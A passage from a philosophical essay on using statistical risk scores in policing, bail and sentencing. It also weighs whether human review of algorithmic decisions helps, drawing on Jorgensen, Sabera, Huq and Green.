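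Most philosophers who defend the right connect it to autonomy, a person's capacity to decide how to live. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that even a highly reliable forecast can't justify locking someone up, because doing so "denies his claim to equal respect as an individual". Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, accepted that an observer who knows what group a man belongs to may think he will very likely offend. But Duff thought the man still decides what to do, and that the state may call him dangerous only once his own criminal conduct has made him so.

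Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, makes the idea more precise. He thinks officials can use generalisations if they respect the person as someone who shapes their own life. The character condition requires officials to treat a person's past choices as that person's own, and the agency condition requires them to recognise that the person can reflect and choose differently in future. A judge could therefore take a man's three burglaries seriously but could not treat a fourth as settled. A score of 24% doesn't obviously break the agency condition, because a man with that score may well stay out of trouble. Jailing him on that basis is harder to defend, since he then never gets the chance to choose.

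Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, argue that autonomy is too broad an idea to explain the right to be treated as an individual. Locking a stranger in a cellar violates the stranger's autonomy, but it would be odd to say that the stranger's main complaint is about not being treated as an individual. They suggest that the right concerns agency, meaning a person's own beliefs, intentions and actions, and add that people sometimes act through groups. On this view, holding a man's part in a jointly planned robbery against him is very different from holding it against him that he is young and male, because young men as a category don't plan anything.

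On a related account, every citizen has a claim to be presumed law-abiding until their own behaviour defeats the presumption. This account suits the early stages of policing. Pasco County's deputies went to people's homes because they expected crime there, and Border Patrol agents treat an unusual car journey as a reason for suspicion. But Jorgensen notes that a conviction defeats the presumption, so the account gives no reason to object when a judge uses a risk score in sentencing. She thinks the right not to be judged by how similar people behaved still protects people after a conviction.

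Jorgensen also doubts that merely predicting someone's behaviour insults them. She thinks the problem arises when officials harm someone because of the prediction. To do that responsibly, an official needs a belief that is strong and resilient, meaning that a little more information would be unlikely to overturn it. A belief based on statistics about similar people often isn't resilient. The invented defendant from the first section had a score of 24%, which fell to 15% once the file showed that he had a job. A judge who detained everyone above 20% would have jailed him if the file had left out his job.

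Her own account is that the right gives each person a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. The benefits include safety and rules people can plan around, and the burdens include stops, searches, wrongful convictions and punishment. Officials must be able to justify their procedures to every person subject to them, and a good average result is not enough. If police jailed 300 people to prevent 180 crimes, they could not justify jailing the 120 who would not have committed one by saying that the city as a whole had gained. Crimes committed by similar people do not weaken those 120 people's claim against being jailed.

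This makes the right less about statistics than its name suggests. Jorgensen says the right is also a reason to oppose cash bail, which requires defendants to pay to go home before trial. Poor defendants stay in jail and often lose their jobs, whether a judge set the amount by instinct or by a risk score.

### Testing the inputs

Jorgensen sets three conditions that every predictor used in criminal law must meet:

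- **Control:** people must be able to act deliberately to avoid or change the predictor, with a real chance of succeeding.
- **Transparency:** people must know that officials use the predictor, clearly enough to act on that knowledge and to criticise the decision.
- **Burdens:** any extra burden that people can't avoid must be outweighed by benefits to the same people who bear it.

Jorgensen asks whether law-abiding people have a realistic way to avoid a predictor. Age at first arrest fails this control condition because nobody can change it afterwards, and an arrest at 14 may reflect an offence, a mistake or a local police campaign. Neighbourhood also fails because, although a tenant can move in theory, a family that can't afford rent elsewhere has no realistic way to do so.

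Friends' arrests are harder to classify, because adults choose their friends. Jorgensen excludes this predictor because it tracks disadvantage. Someone who grew up in a heavily policed district will know more people with arrest records than an equally careful person from a quiet suburb. The law scholar Barbara Underwood warned in 1979 that some things people can control should still not be used as predictors, because they belong to private life. A rule that penalised people for their friends' arrests would press them to drop a friend, or a brother, who had been arrested.

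Time since last offence does much better. It improves with every year a person stays out of trouble, and anyone can understand it. But if the database counts arrests as offences, the police partly control the predictor, because each new arrest resets it to zero. Counting only convictions would largely fix this.

Even a predictor that people control can fail the transparency condition. Eric Loomis could not have known in advance how much each of his COMPAS answers would count against him, because the company kept the weights secret. If machine learning shows that a harmless habit correlates with crime, the habit becomes suspicious after people have already formed it, much as if the state had passed a retroactive law.

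The usual objection to publishing predictors is that criminals would exploit them. Jorgensen answers that gaming matters only when someone can easily change the predictor and still commit the crime. If police openly treat buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser as a warning sign, a would-be bomber who avoids buying it has also lost a way to make a bomb. But if Border Patrol published its signs of smuggling, such as a rental car or a back road, a smuggler could easily switch cars. Jorgensen would treat this as a sign that the predictor is too weakly connected to crime to justify stopping people. A drawback of her position is that weak clues may sometimes be all the police have against a careful smuggler.

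Whether the burdens condition is met depends on what officials do with the score. If they use it to text a defendant about a court date, the defendant loses almost nothing and may avoid a warrant for missing it. But a defendant jailed for a month may lose a job and gets only a tiny share of any fall in crime, so the harm to that defendant far outweighs the benefit.

Jorgensen concludes that prediction is permissible in principle, but that its most common uses for bail and street crime are not. The strongest predictors of street crime mostly measure disadvantage, such as unemployment and insecure housing. She also argues that the gain from predicting any one offence is small compared with the harm of a false positive, because thefts do limited damage that can be compensated and murders are very hard to predict. That part of the argument is empirical, so a tool that predicted shootings much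 better would weaken it, though the objection about control would remain.

Predictive policing of white-collar crime may meet the conditions, because one fraud can have many victims, such crime tends to be more predictable, and the suspects are usually well off enough that extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance. A tax office that used published features of company accounts to choose whom to audit would meet the conditions far more easily than a court that used a defendant's postcode to refuse bail.

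Removing the forbidden predictors could leave a tool with very little predictive power. According to research that Jorgensen cites, a crude model using only date of birth and number of earlier convictions predicted rearrest better than COMPAS, but her control condition would exclude date of birth. She admits that nobody knows how well a tool restricted to acceptable predictors could predict.

Some reformers would use scores only to help people, by releasing those with low scores and ignoring high ones. Jorgensen worries that the benefits would go to people without markers of disadvantage, and that the public would lose interest in reform once only marginalised groups remained in jail. She suggests that a partial fix may be worse than none. This seems too pessimistic, because the loss of public interest is a guess, while the people released would be home that night. Her point about who would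 benefit is stronger, and a county could test it by checking who was released.

### Should punishment depend on prediction at all?

Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, thinks Jorgensen concedes too much. Sabera combines Eidelson's account with negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve. On this view, adding a year to a sentence because of a risk score punishes the prisoner for something they haven't done, which is wrong even if the score is accurate and fair to every group. Sabera applies the same rule to policing, and would allow algorithms only to look for the causes of crime, to guide long-term policies such as education and reducing poverty.

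Sabera also doubts that anyone can separate what people control from what they don't. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how often a person feels discouraged. People who have faced years of discrimination have more reason to feel discouraged, even if the feeling may seem to be within their control. (One sentence in Sabera's paper reverses Jorgensen's control condition, as if predictors had to be beyond a person's control. Jorgensen requires them to be within it, and Sabera's objection makes sense only against that requirement.) Jorgensen has a partial answer, because her test already requires that people have a real chance to avoid a predictor. Applied strictly, it would also exclude the question about discouragement, further shortening the list of permissible predictors.

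Sabera also objects that Jorgensen would have the state use predictions against fraudsters but not against murderers, although murder is worse. This objection would be serious if predictions lengthened fraudsters' sentences, a possibility Jorgensen leaves open, but it is much weaker against audits. Auditing a bank doesn't punish it, so the state isn't treating fraud as worse than murder.

How much Sabera's view rules out depends on whether desert sets a fixed penalty or only a ceiling. Suppose two men commit the same kind of burglary, which deserves at most three years. A judge gives the man with a risk score of 40% the full three years and the man with a score of 20% only two. Neither man gets more than he deserves. If desert is only a ceiling, the judge has shown leniency to one of them, but if equal crimes deserve equal punishment, the judge has made the other serve an extra year because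 of what people like him did. Sabera accepts that negative retributivism allows some forward-looking considerations, but insists that punishment must be based on a person's actions and not on statistics about a group, which implies that the judge was wrong.

*Can Retributivism and Risk Assessment Be Reconciled?* suggests that if punishment should depend on an offender's character as well as the crime, a risk score might be relevant to what the offender deserves. But this works only if the score measures character. A score can be high because someone is homeless and hungry, and a judge who treated that as bad character would be punishing poverty.

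In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026), the legal philosopher Tatiana Dancy focuses on the variables used to score people. She argues that decisions about punishment should respond to how people behave when they have real options, with the knowledge and resources to take them. Employment status can fall short of this demanding standard. An unemployed person can in principle lower their score by finding work, but in a town with no jobs, being out of work shows little about anyone's choices.

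Dancy's examples in *Algorithms that predict crime are watching* (2024) show how many factors existing tools would have to drop. England's Offender Assessment System considers whether the person has been a victim of domestic violence, and COMPAS covers parental divorce and childhood abuse. Prisons in New South Wales use a tool that covers criminal friends, money problems and frequent changes of address, and prisoners who score high on it may be denied parole. All of these facts may help prediction. But if a woman's abuse by a partner raises her score, and the score lengthens her time in prison, then the state has punished her for a crime committed against her.

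Dancy would let only bad behaviour increase a penalty, and would require public bodies to publish the facts behind each prediction. She doesn't object to algorithms as such. Her rule would still let a judge count earlier convictions. That is harder to justify on Sabera's stricter view, because the offender has already served the sentences for them.

### Every judgement generalises

The strongest reply to all of this is that nobody ever judges a person without generalising. Munch and Knudsen report that the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines treating someone as an individual as taking account of "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". By this definition, a judge who ignores a good risk score may fail to treat the defendant as an individual. A man who looks frightening in court but belongs to a group with a 5% rearrest rate would want the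 judge to know that rate.

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued against drawing a sharp contrast between profiles and personal judgement. Denise Meyerson's *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures* (2009) describes his example of customs officers looking for drug couriers. One team follows a written profile and searches anyone who paid cash, is travelling alone and wears loose clothing. Another team relies on experience. But the experienced officers learned what couriers look like from earlier couriers, so they are also using a profile, though an unwritten one, and the two methods differ at most in degree.

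Meyerson makes the same point about psychiatrists who assess prisoners. A psychiatrist who interviews a man for two hours and calls him dangerous is comparing him with earlier patients who behaved similarly. Without that comparison the opinion would be a guess. The Illinois parole board of the 1930s had a psychiatrist's report as well as Burgess's table, and on this view both were based on how similar people had behaved, although only Burgess had written down his figures.

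Detectives also rely on generalisations, about murders when they suspect a murdered woman's husband and about eyewitnesses when they trust one. Liu and Liang (2020), who go on to defend the idea of respecting individuality, give an everyday example. Someone who hears one person call another "sweetie" concludes that they are a couple, because usually only couples talk that way. Evidence that seems to be about these two people in particular supports that conclusion because of a pattern among couples in general.

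Generalising about people is also often harmless. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) imagines a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket and runs to an adult in uniform, expecting help. The child has judged a stranger entirely by the group the stranger seems to belong to, and has done nothing wrong. So group-based judgement can't be wrong in itself. Beeghly still thinks people are sometimes right to complain about it. In 1965 a lunch counter in Philadelphia told staff to refuse service to troublemakers, and they took this to mean anyone who looked gay or gender non-conforming. Protesters wanted the staff to look at how each customer behaved, which would have been a reasonable demand even if gay customers had been rowdier on average.

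The sceptics therefore refute the simplest version of the right, on which judging anyone by a generalisation wrongs them. Their arguments are weaker against Eidelson and Jorgensen, who already accept generalisations and ask which ones may justify harming someone. Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition turns the right into a general duty to be careful with evidence. A judge could satisfy the definition by considering every available fact about a defendant, including his parents' divorce. Dancy and Jorgensen think that even such a thorough judge would wrong him, because he had no say over the divorce.

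### Clues and statistics

Many lawyers still feel a difference between a clue left by a crime and a statistic about people like the suspect. Meyerson uses a case invented by the law professor Charles Nesson. Twenty-five identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with a guard. One hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The only witness is too far away to recognise anybody. If prosecutors charge one of the prisoners, John, the probability that he is guilty is 96%. Almost nobody would convict him on that probability alone. The same evidence would also convict each of the other prisoners, including the one who hid.

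One explanation, defended in *Statistical Evidence* (2013), is that good evidence is sensitive, meaning roughly that it would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. If John had hidden in the shed, the figure of 24 out of 25 would have been the same, but a witness close enough to see his face would probably have given a different account.

*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) describes an explanation based on incentives. If 99% of a concert's audience sneaked in and a court fined everyone because each person probably had no ticket, buying a ticket would be pointless, since the fine would depend on what everyone else did. Similarly, suppose an unidentified ride-sharing car injures a pedestrian in a town where 80% of such cars are Ubers. If courts always blamed Uber because of that figure, its competitors' drivers would have less reason to be careful. If a witness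 who is right 80% of the time identified the car as an Uber, the probability would be the same, but those drivers would keep their reason to be careful, because a company's liability would still depend on whose car it was.

Di Bello and O'Neil also argue, in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, that innocent defendants facing similar charges should not run unequal risks of wrongful conviction. If juries could use profiles, an innocent man who fitted the profile would face a higher risk than an innocent man who didn't. In their view, eyewitness evidence doesn't create this inequality.

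These explanations concern trials, and they are harder to use against risk scores. A trial concerns a past event, which may have left traces. A crime that hasn't happened yet has left none, so any evidence about it depends on a generalisation. Even a threat the person made last week matters because people who make threats sometimes carry them out. The distinction between clues and statistics therefore can't separate good predictions from bad ones as neatly as it sorts evidence in court. It does show that a prediction can't meet the standard courts expect before they punish someone for a crime.

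The prisoners in the yard are also an unfair comparison for most risk scores. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) distinguishes statistics like theirs, where being in the yard is only incidentally connected to the killing, from profiles built on features such as previous convictions, which people think have a real link to the offence. Most scholars agree that a profile can't prove guilt on its own, but many think it can add to the case, and some think it can be more informative than an eyewitness. A man's three convictions for assault reflect something he did. If he had been peaceful, they would probably not be in the file, but his postcode would probably be the same. This gives a rough order among inputs, with recent threats ahead of old convictions and both well ahead of postcodes, which is close to the order that Jorgensen's control condition would produce.

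The amount of harm at stake may matter more than the kind of evidence. Jorgensen proposed this in an earlier paper, published under the name Bolinger, *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*. How much support a belief needs before someone may act on it plausibly depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The customs officers' profile could then justify opening a suitcase, which delays an innocent traveller by ten minutes, but fall far short of justifying a prison sentence. Schauer's argument is most persuasive in cases like the suitcase, and Duff's in cases like the prison sentence.

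### Preventive detention

Preventive detention means confining people to stop them from doing harm rather than to punish them for something they have done. Courts use it when they hold a defendant before trial because they consider the defendant dangerous. Some American states can confine sex offenders indefinitely after their sentences end if a "mental abnormality" makes them likely to commit more sexual violence. Health authorities can quarantine people who have been exposed to a contagious disease.

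Meyerson gives a simplified example in which 400 violent offenders have served their sentences and three in four will offend again. If the state keeps them all in prison, it confines 100 people who would not offend again. If it releases them all, 300 will offend again, and each new victim of violence has a serious grievance too.

American law professors Alan Dershowitz and Christopher Slobogin argue that trials also rely on probabilities and convict some innocent people, so false positives are no special reason to reject preventive detention. Meyerson answers that trials and predictions differ in more than their error rates. No court would convict John just because 24 of the 25 prisoners were guilty, even though that makes his guilt very probable, yet the case for detaining any one of the 400 has the same form. Others reply that detention isn't punishment, so the state may balance the detainee's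 interests against the public's. Meyerson thinks this exaggerates the difference between being locked up as punishment and being locked up to protect others. She concludes that the community should bear most of the risk of error, though she accepts that the state may restrict liberty to protect the public in some exceptional cases.

Quarantine poses a problem for the view that the state may never confine people on the basis of statistics. Most people accept quarantine, although those confined have done nothing wrong and many turn out not to be infected. Defenders of autonomy can reply that it relies on a forecast about a virus, not about anyone's choices, so it doesn't imply that the person will choose badly. This explains why quarantine is less insulting than confining someone for a predicted crime, but not why the state should protect people from an infection and leave them exposed to an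 equally likely and equally serious assault.

Sabera allows detention in rare cases of grave danger if it is based on the person's own suspicious actions, and treats posing such a danger as a way of deserving detention. This stretches the idea of desert. If the actions are already a crime, as preparing an armed robbery is in many countries, the state can prosecute and needs no special power. If they aren't a crime, it is unclear what the person has done to deserve detention. Sabera accepts that, under the principle, it would be wrong to go back in time and kill the young Hitler, or to confine a released war criminal merely because he is likely to incite genocide.

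If supporters of preventive detention think a 75% risk is enough to keep a man in prison after he has served his sentence, they should also be willing to imprison a man with the same risk and no convictions, since he is just as dangerous. Few would accept that. They could say that the first man lost his presumption of harmlessness through his own crime, but that relies on Duff's idea that people lose it only through their own conduct. They would also have to explain why serving the sentence doesn't restore the presumption, or how many years of good behaviour would.

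The choice is easier with real forecasts than in Meyerson's example. Jorgensen cites ProPublica's finding that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS rated likely to commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. At that rate, if the state confined 400 such people to prevent violent crime, about 320 of them would not have been arrested for one anyway. Some of the 320 might have been violent without being caught. But even someone who would keep all of Meyerson's 400 in prison could consistently release these 400.

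## Does it matter that a machine makes the judgement?

Whether officials may judge people by how others behaved is a separate question from whether a machine may do the judging. The objections to judging people by statistics apply even without a computer. In the 1930s, sociologists in Illinois looked prisoners up in Burgess's table by hand, and a man with 11 points got the same 22.7% that software would have given him. A machine can also judge someone without statistics about other people, as a speed camera does when it fines a driver for the driver's own speed.

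Few decisions come from a machine alone. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq points out that people design every model and often keep adjusting it afterwards. If any human involvement were enough, every risk score would already count as a human decision. He concludes that the demand for a human decision makes sense only as a demand that a person look at the individual case after the machine has produced its result. That leaves the question of what people lose if nobody does.

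### What people dislike about automated decisions

People who complain about automated decisions often mix the two questions. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about invented cases in which a computer had made a decision against someone, such as refusing a loan or promotion, denying cheap car insurance or freezing a bank account. None of the cases involved the police, and the participants had nothing at stake.

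Some participants objected to a machine making the decision. One called the refusal of a promotion impersonal, and another complained that a computer left no room to negotiate. The remark in the study's title is an objection to statistics, and a prisoner could have said the same about Burgess's table. Other participants had no complaint, or doubted that fairness applied to a computer that does what people tell it to. Several accepted a refusal if the person could have acted differently, but not if it depended on gender or place of birth. This view is close to Jorgensen's control condition.

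Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments on whether explanations made decisions seem fairer. In the first, 325 people read a series of cases with one style of explanation throughout, or with none, and the style made little difference. In the second, 65 people saw the same applicant refused four times, with a different explanation each time, and the style mattered. They tended to rate a refusal as less fair when the explanation described a similar past customer than when it stated what the applicant would have had to change. For example, an insurer told a driver called Sarah that a similar customer, Claire, had gone on to have an accident. People may have rated this explanation lower because it shows plainly that Sarah is being judged by what happened to Claire. If so, being open about actuarial inference may make people like it less.

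The experiments can't show that people find machines less fair than human officials, because no group judged the same decisions made by a human. But the comments show that neither a more courteous computer nor a human official who read out the same percentage would satisfy everyone.

### Facts that the model has no column for

The invented formula in the first section gave a man with three earlier arrests and no job a score of 24%. Suppose all three arrests came from a feud with a neighbour who has since moved away. The model uses the number of arrests but not the reasons for them. A judge who asked the man about his record could learn about the feud and give the arrests less weight.

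Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, uses the term individual justice for assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, because a model treats people as their features. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) applies this even to models that computer scientists call "individually fair", which must give similar results to people who are similar in ways that matter to the task. These models still give everyone with the same features the same result, so adding features makes the groups smaller but never produces an assessment of one person.

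Binns separates individual justice from two other ideals, consistency and fairness. Consistency requires officials to treat like cases alike, and software does this well because it gives two men with identical files the same 24%. Fairness, in the egalitarian sense, requires that people not suffer for circumstances they aren't responsible for. Designers can build some of this into a model. For example, a college could treat an admissions test score of 1,500 from an applicant who faced more obstacles as equal to 1,600 from one who faced fewer. Both ideals compare people with each other, so a system could satisfy both and still have nobody to ask the man about his neighbour.

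The previous section's reply, that every judgement generalises, also applies here. A judge who discounts the arrests is relying on a belief that people stop fighting with neighbours who have left. If individual justice meant ignoring everything learned from earlier cases, no human could provide it either. But a person, unlike a scoring model, can take account of something that nobody thought to list in advance. This claim is weaker than Binns's, but it is enough for the case of the man with the feud. The claim also depends on the kind of machine. A language model that read the whole case file might notice the feud, and anyone who objected to letting it decide would need a different reason.

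Binns himself acknowledges that officials may find it hard to reconcile individual justice with consistency and fairness, and that they may apply human judgement unevenly. If one judge asks about the arrests and another doesn't, two men with identical stories get different treatment. A judge is also more likely to hear about the neighbour if the man has a good lawyer.

Huq starts with a case that seems to favour human review. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq agrees that the case is troubling, but a right to human review would also help people whom the system had flagged correctly, and the reviewer can't easily tell the two groups apart. People with money and education would probably appeal most often.

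In the earlier best-case example, the tool wrongly flags 120 of every 1,000 people and misses another 120 who will offend, for a total of 240 mistakes. Suppose a reviewer clears half of the 120 wrongly flagged people and a third of the 180 rightly flagged ones. That corrects 60 mistakes and adds 60 new ones, so the total stays at 240. A slightly worse reviewer would increase the total. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is worse than releasing a dangerous one could still call the review a success, but raising the tool's threshold for flagging people might achieve much the same without reviewers.

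Huq also argues that if the data leave out something important, the agency should add it for everyone, and that correcting one case at a time may delay that change. Adding the missing data works for facts that recur, such as employment, but not for the feud, because no agency will have a column for every unusual fact that could matter.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Huq wouldn't use machines for decisions with a moral element. He counts bail as a suitable use because it involves predicting behaviour. But only the chance of rearrest is a matter of prediction. Whether a 24% chance justifies jailing the man is a moral judgement, and so is whether the feud should count in his favour. By Huq's own standard, a machine could estimate the chance but shouldn't decide whether to jail him.

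### Asking for reasons, and finding someone to blame

Huq doubts that being able to ask a judge why one was jailed separates human judgement from a machine's as much as it seems to. Officials often give no reasons, and courts reject many appeals without explanation. Software does rest on reasons, but its designers supplied them earlier, and reasons written into code are harder to change after the event than a judge's account of a ruling. He adds that defendants may understand a court little better than an algorithm, and that standing before a hurried official who airs one's failings can be more humiliating than getting a result from a computer.

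These are good points about reasons for a rule. A designer can explain, perhaps better than a judge, why earlier arrests count in general. But the designer has never heard of the man with the feud and can't tell him why those three arrests should count against him. A state that wants to lock someone up owes that person an explanation of their own case as well as of the rule.

Some complaints about unexplained scores are about secrecy. Publishing the COMPAS weights would have let Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, show whether the mistake on his questionnaire mattered, without changing who made the decision. An official had made that mistake, so human involvement had not protected him.

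Accountability is a harder problem, because automation spreads responsibility among several people who can each blame another. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his face. The technology companies blamed the officers who had used the software. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies had chosen to put the system into use, Green thinks they were more responsible than the officers.

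Facial recognition identifies people rather than predicting what they will do, but blame could shift in the same way with a risk score. If a judge jails the man with the feud, the judge can cite the score, the vendor can say that judges make the decision, and the county that set the threshold need not appear in the case. The man can appeal against the judge's decision, but the judge may not be the one who can change the rule.

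### One rule for everyone

Suppose a county has 20 judges, and one of them wrongly believes that unemployed defendants always flee. Roughly one unemployed defendant in 20 will suffer for it. If a developer builds the same mistake into a risk score that every judge follows, it affects every unemployed defendant, and no courtroom produces different results that might expose the error. Chicago's police, for example, left everyone's scores out of date for more than two years.

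Huq treats the single rule as an advantage. An agency can correct a biased model once for everybody, whereas retraining 20 judges is slow and may fail. His main example of what happens without a common rule comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, instructions for calculating prison terms that he regards as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial gaps.

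Huq doubts that judges were at last responding to facts the guidelines had left out, as a defender of individual justice could say. The larger gap between judges doesn't rule this out, since judges might differ in how well they notice such facts. But the gap means that a defendant's sentence came to depend more on which judge got the case, which is hard to justify as attention to the defendant.

The case for a single rule depends on somebody checking the rule and having the power to correct it. Huq also acknowledges the drawback that designers must state a model's goal fully in advance, whereas human discretion lets the law develop as unforeseen cases arise. Huq thinks other institutions could develop the law instead, but a police force that buys a scoring system isn't obliged to create them.

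### Suspicion in bulk

Suppose 100,000 cars use a road each day and ten of them carry drugs. An officer has time to observe 200 cars and wrongly suspects 1% of the innocent drivers, or about two people. Software with the same error rate checks every car and wrongly flags about 1,000 drivers. If it also catches nine of the ten smugglers, fewer than one in 100 flagged drivers is a smuggler. The software is as accurate as the officer about each innocent driver, but it does more harm because checking another car takes almost no effort, so it checks them all.

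Huq recognises that machine decisions make it easier for the state to use its powers. Requiring a human decision slows the state down, which he thinks may be valuable for lethal drone strikes. But he doesn't think an individual right to a human decision is the way to limit powerful agencies. People would have to invoke it one at a time, and he notes that in criminal procedure the state has often found ways around the rights that defendants gained.

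*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, November 2026) uses the term "synthetic suspicion" for cases in which "AI creates the justification for police actions". Its examples include the Border Patrol's flagging of unusual car journeys and the case of a woman on a road trip across several states in September 2025, whom an officer stopped because her driving pattern had been marked as suspicious.

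He also describes ELITE, a tool that the company Palantir developed for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It combines government and commercial data into files on people the agency might deport, and scores how likely they are to be at an address. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon court case that a raid had started from an ELITE lead, and that he didn't know what data the lead came from. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said ICE officials told him that officers could disregard a birth certificate if a face-scanning app identified someone as a foreigner. This is a political opponent's account, but if it is accurate, officers could give the software's output more weight than an official document.

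Laperruque's cases don't all involve prediction, since ELITE locates people and the app identifies them. Some of the drivers' complaints are about police hiding the real reason for a stop, which they could also do to protect a human informant. The Oregon testimony shows most clearly what automation adds. A customs officer with a rough profile of drug couriers could tell a court what he noticed about a passenger, but the ICE officer could say only that the system had pointed to a place. More accurate leads would mean fewer mistaken raids, but he still couldn't have explained why he went there, and nobody could have cross-examined him about whether the grounds were good.

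### Why a human check often fails

Governments usually respond to all these worries by requiring human oversight. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that do so. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can get around a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on each result. Giving the reviewer real power to disagree helps less than one might expect, because people tend to defer to automated systems, a habit psychologists call automation bias. They fail to act because the system raised no alert, or they follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. London police checking matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. People also reject good advice, and judges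 who overrule risk scores often do so to detain someone the tool would have released.

Policymakers often propose explaining the software to its reviewers. In some studies Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduced automation bias but didn't remove it. Risk scores also seem to change what people consider. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, participants who saw a score gave risk more weight relative to other factors. This is a problem for the man with the feud, whose judge is supposed to consider more than the 24%.

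Green traces much of this to agencies adopting software because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its bad predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves. This is less of a problem when a reviewer's job is to find facts the model lacks. A judge can ask about three arrests without being better than the model at predicting. Rules that gave reviewers this narrower job, and time to do it, might work better than a general instruction to supervise.

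Some evidence suggests that human oversight can work. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their tool's errors, and people work better with an algorithm if they commit to a view before seeing its answer. Durham's police did something similar by requiring officers to record their own forecasts. Green's evidence stops at 2022, and some of it comes from laypeople in experiments. It is enough to show that agencies shouldn't assume oversight works, but not to rule out effective oversight.

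Green's second criticism is that the promise of human oversight makes people accept tools they would otherwise reject. An agency can praise software as more objective than its staff and, when critics object, reply that staff make the decisions. Austria's public employment service did both with an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. It praised the algorithm's precision but described it as only a "second opinion". The Wisconsin court that let judges consult COMPAS scores also relied on the judges' discretion. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score is useful only if it sometimes changes the sentence a judge gives, and that influence is what worried the court.

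Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement between reviewers and the algorithm as proof of real oversight. Green argues that if an algorithm needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Even perfect oversight would only remove errors. If the objection to visiting people at home for predicted crimes is that they have done nothing yet, correcting every bad prediction would not answer it, but would make the programme easier to defend.

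### Making the agency justify itself first

Green would instead shift the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved.

The justification must first address "red lines", which are uses that no amount of accuracy or supervision could make acceptable. Green counts predictive policing and police use of facial recognition among them. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the task, is open to inspection, and meets a higher standard when mistakes would do more harm.

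| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Bail decisions require discretion, since judges have to balance risk against liberty, family and much else. Even an excellent risk score would therefore be justified only if there were evidence that judges decide better with it than without it. Green proposes that agencies test this first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch. None of the policies in Green's survey required such tests before deployment.

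The second stage is democratic approval. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before using a surveillance technology, city departments must report on it and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could adapt the existing procedure for new regulations, which requires them to invite and respond to public comments.

Huq also looks beyond the individual reviewer, but he proposes a different remedy, a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". He means more than statistical calibration. The tool should not rely on flawed data, should meet professional standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. Such a right would help someone scored by a bad tool, but not someone who thinks the state shouldn't be scoring people for this purpose. Green's procedure, by contrast, makes the agency answer that person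 before the tool exists.

Green's procedure is itself biased towards human decisions. In most of the cases in the table, people go on deciding unless research favours the algorithm, yet nobody requires judges to prove that they decide well alone. If a tested tool would jail fewer harmless people, delaying it for reports and hearings also does harm. Green answers that an agency can turn down an algorithm and still pursue other reforms.

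Approval by vote also protects some people better than others. Most residents of a city will never appear on a list of likely offenders, so they could approve one at little risk to themselves. Those most likely to be on it include teenagers, who can't vote, and people with convictions, whom a council may be reluctant to hear. Green describes broad public participation as an unsolved problem. A council would have to seek out the people on a list to learn what it would do to them.

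## Do the predictions prevent crime, and are they better than human judgement?

An agency that had to justify a scoring system in advance, as Green proposes, would need evidence that its forecasts come true and that people are safer when officials act on them. Researchers have studied the accuracy of such forecasts far more than the effects of acting on them. Serious violence is also hard to forecast because it is rare, a problem that would remain even without racial bias or bad software.

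### The arithmetic of rare events

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 100 will shoot somebody next year. A police tool flags 80 of them and wrongly flags only 2% of the other 99,900 people, which is 1,998 people. The tool therefore flags 2,078 people in all, with about 25 false positives for each correct flag.

The tool is still informative, because a flagged person has a 3.8% chance of shooting somebody, about 38 times the average adult's. The police could truthfully emphasise that higher risk, and a defence lawyer could truthfully say that 96% of the people on the list will shoot nobody.

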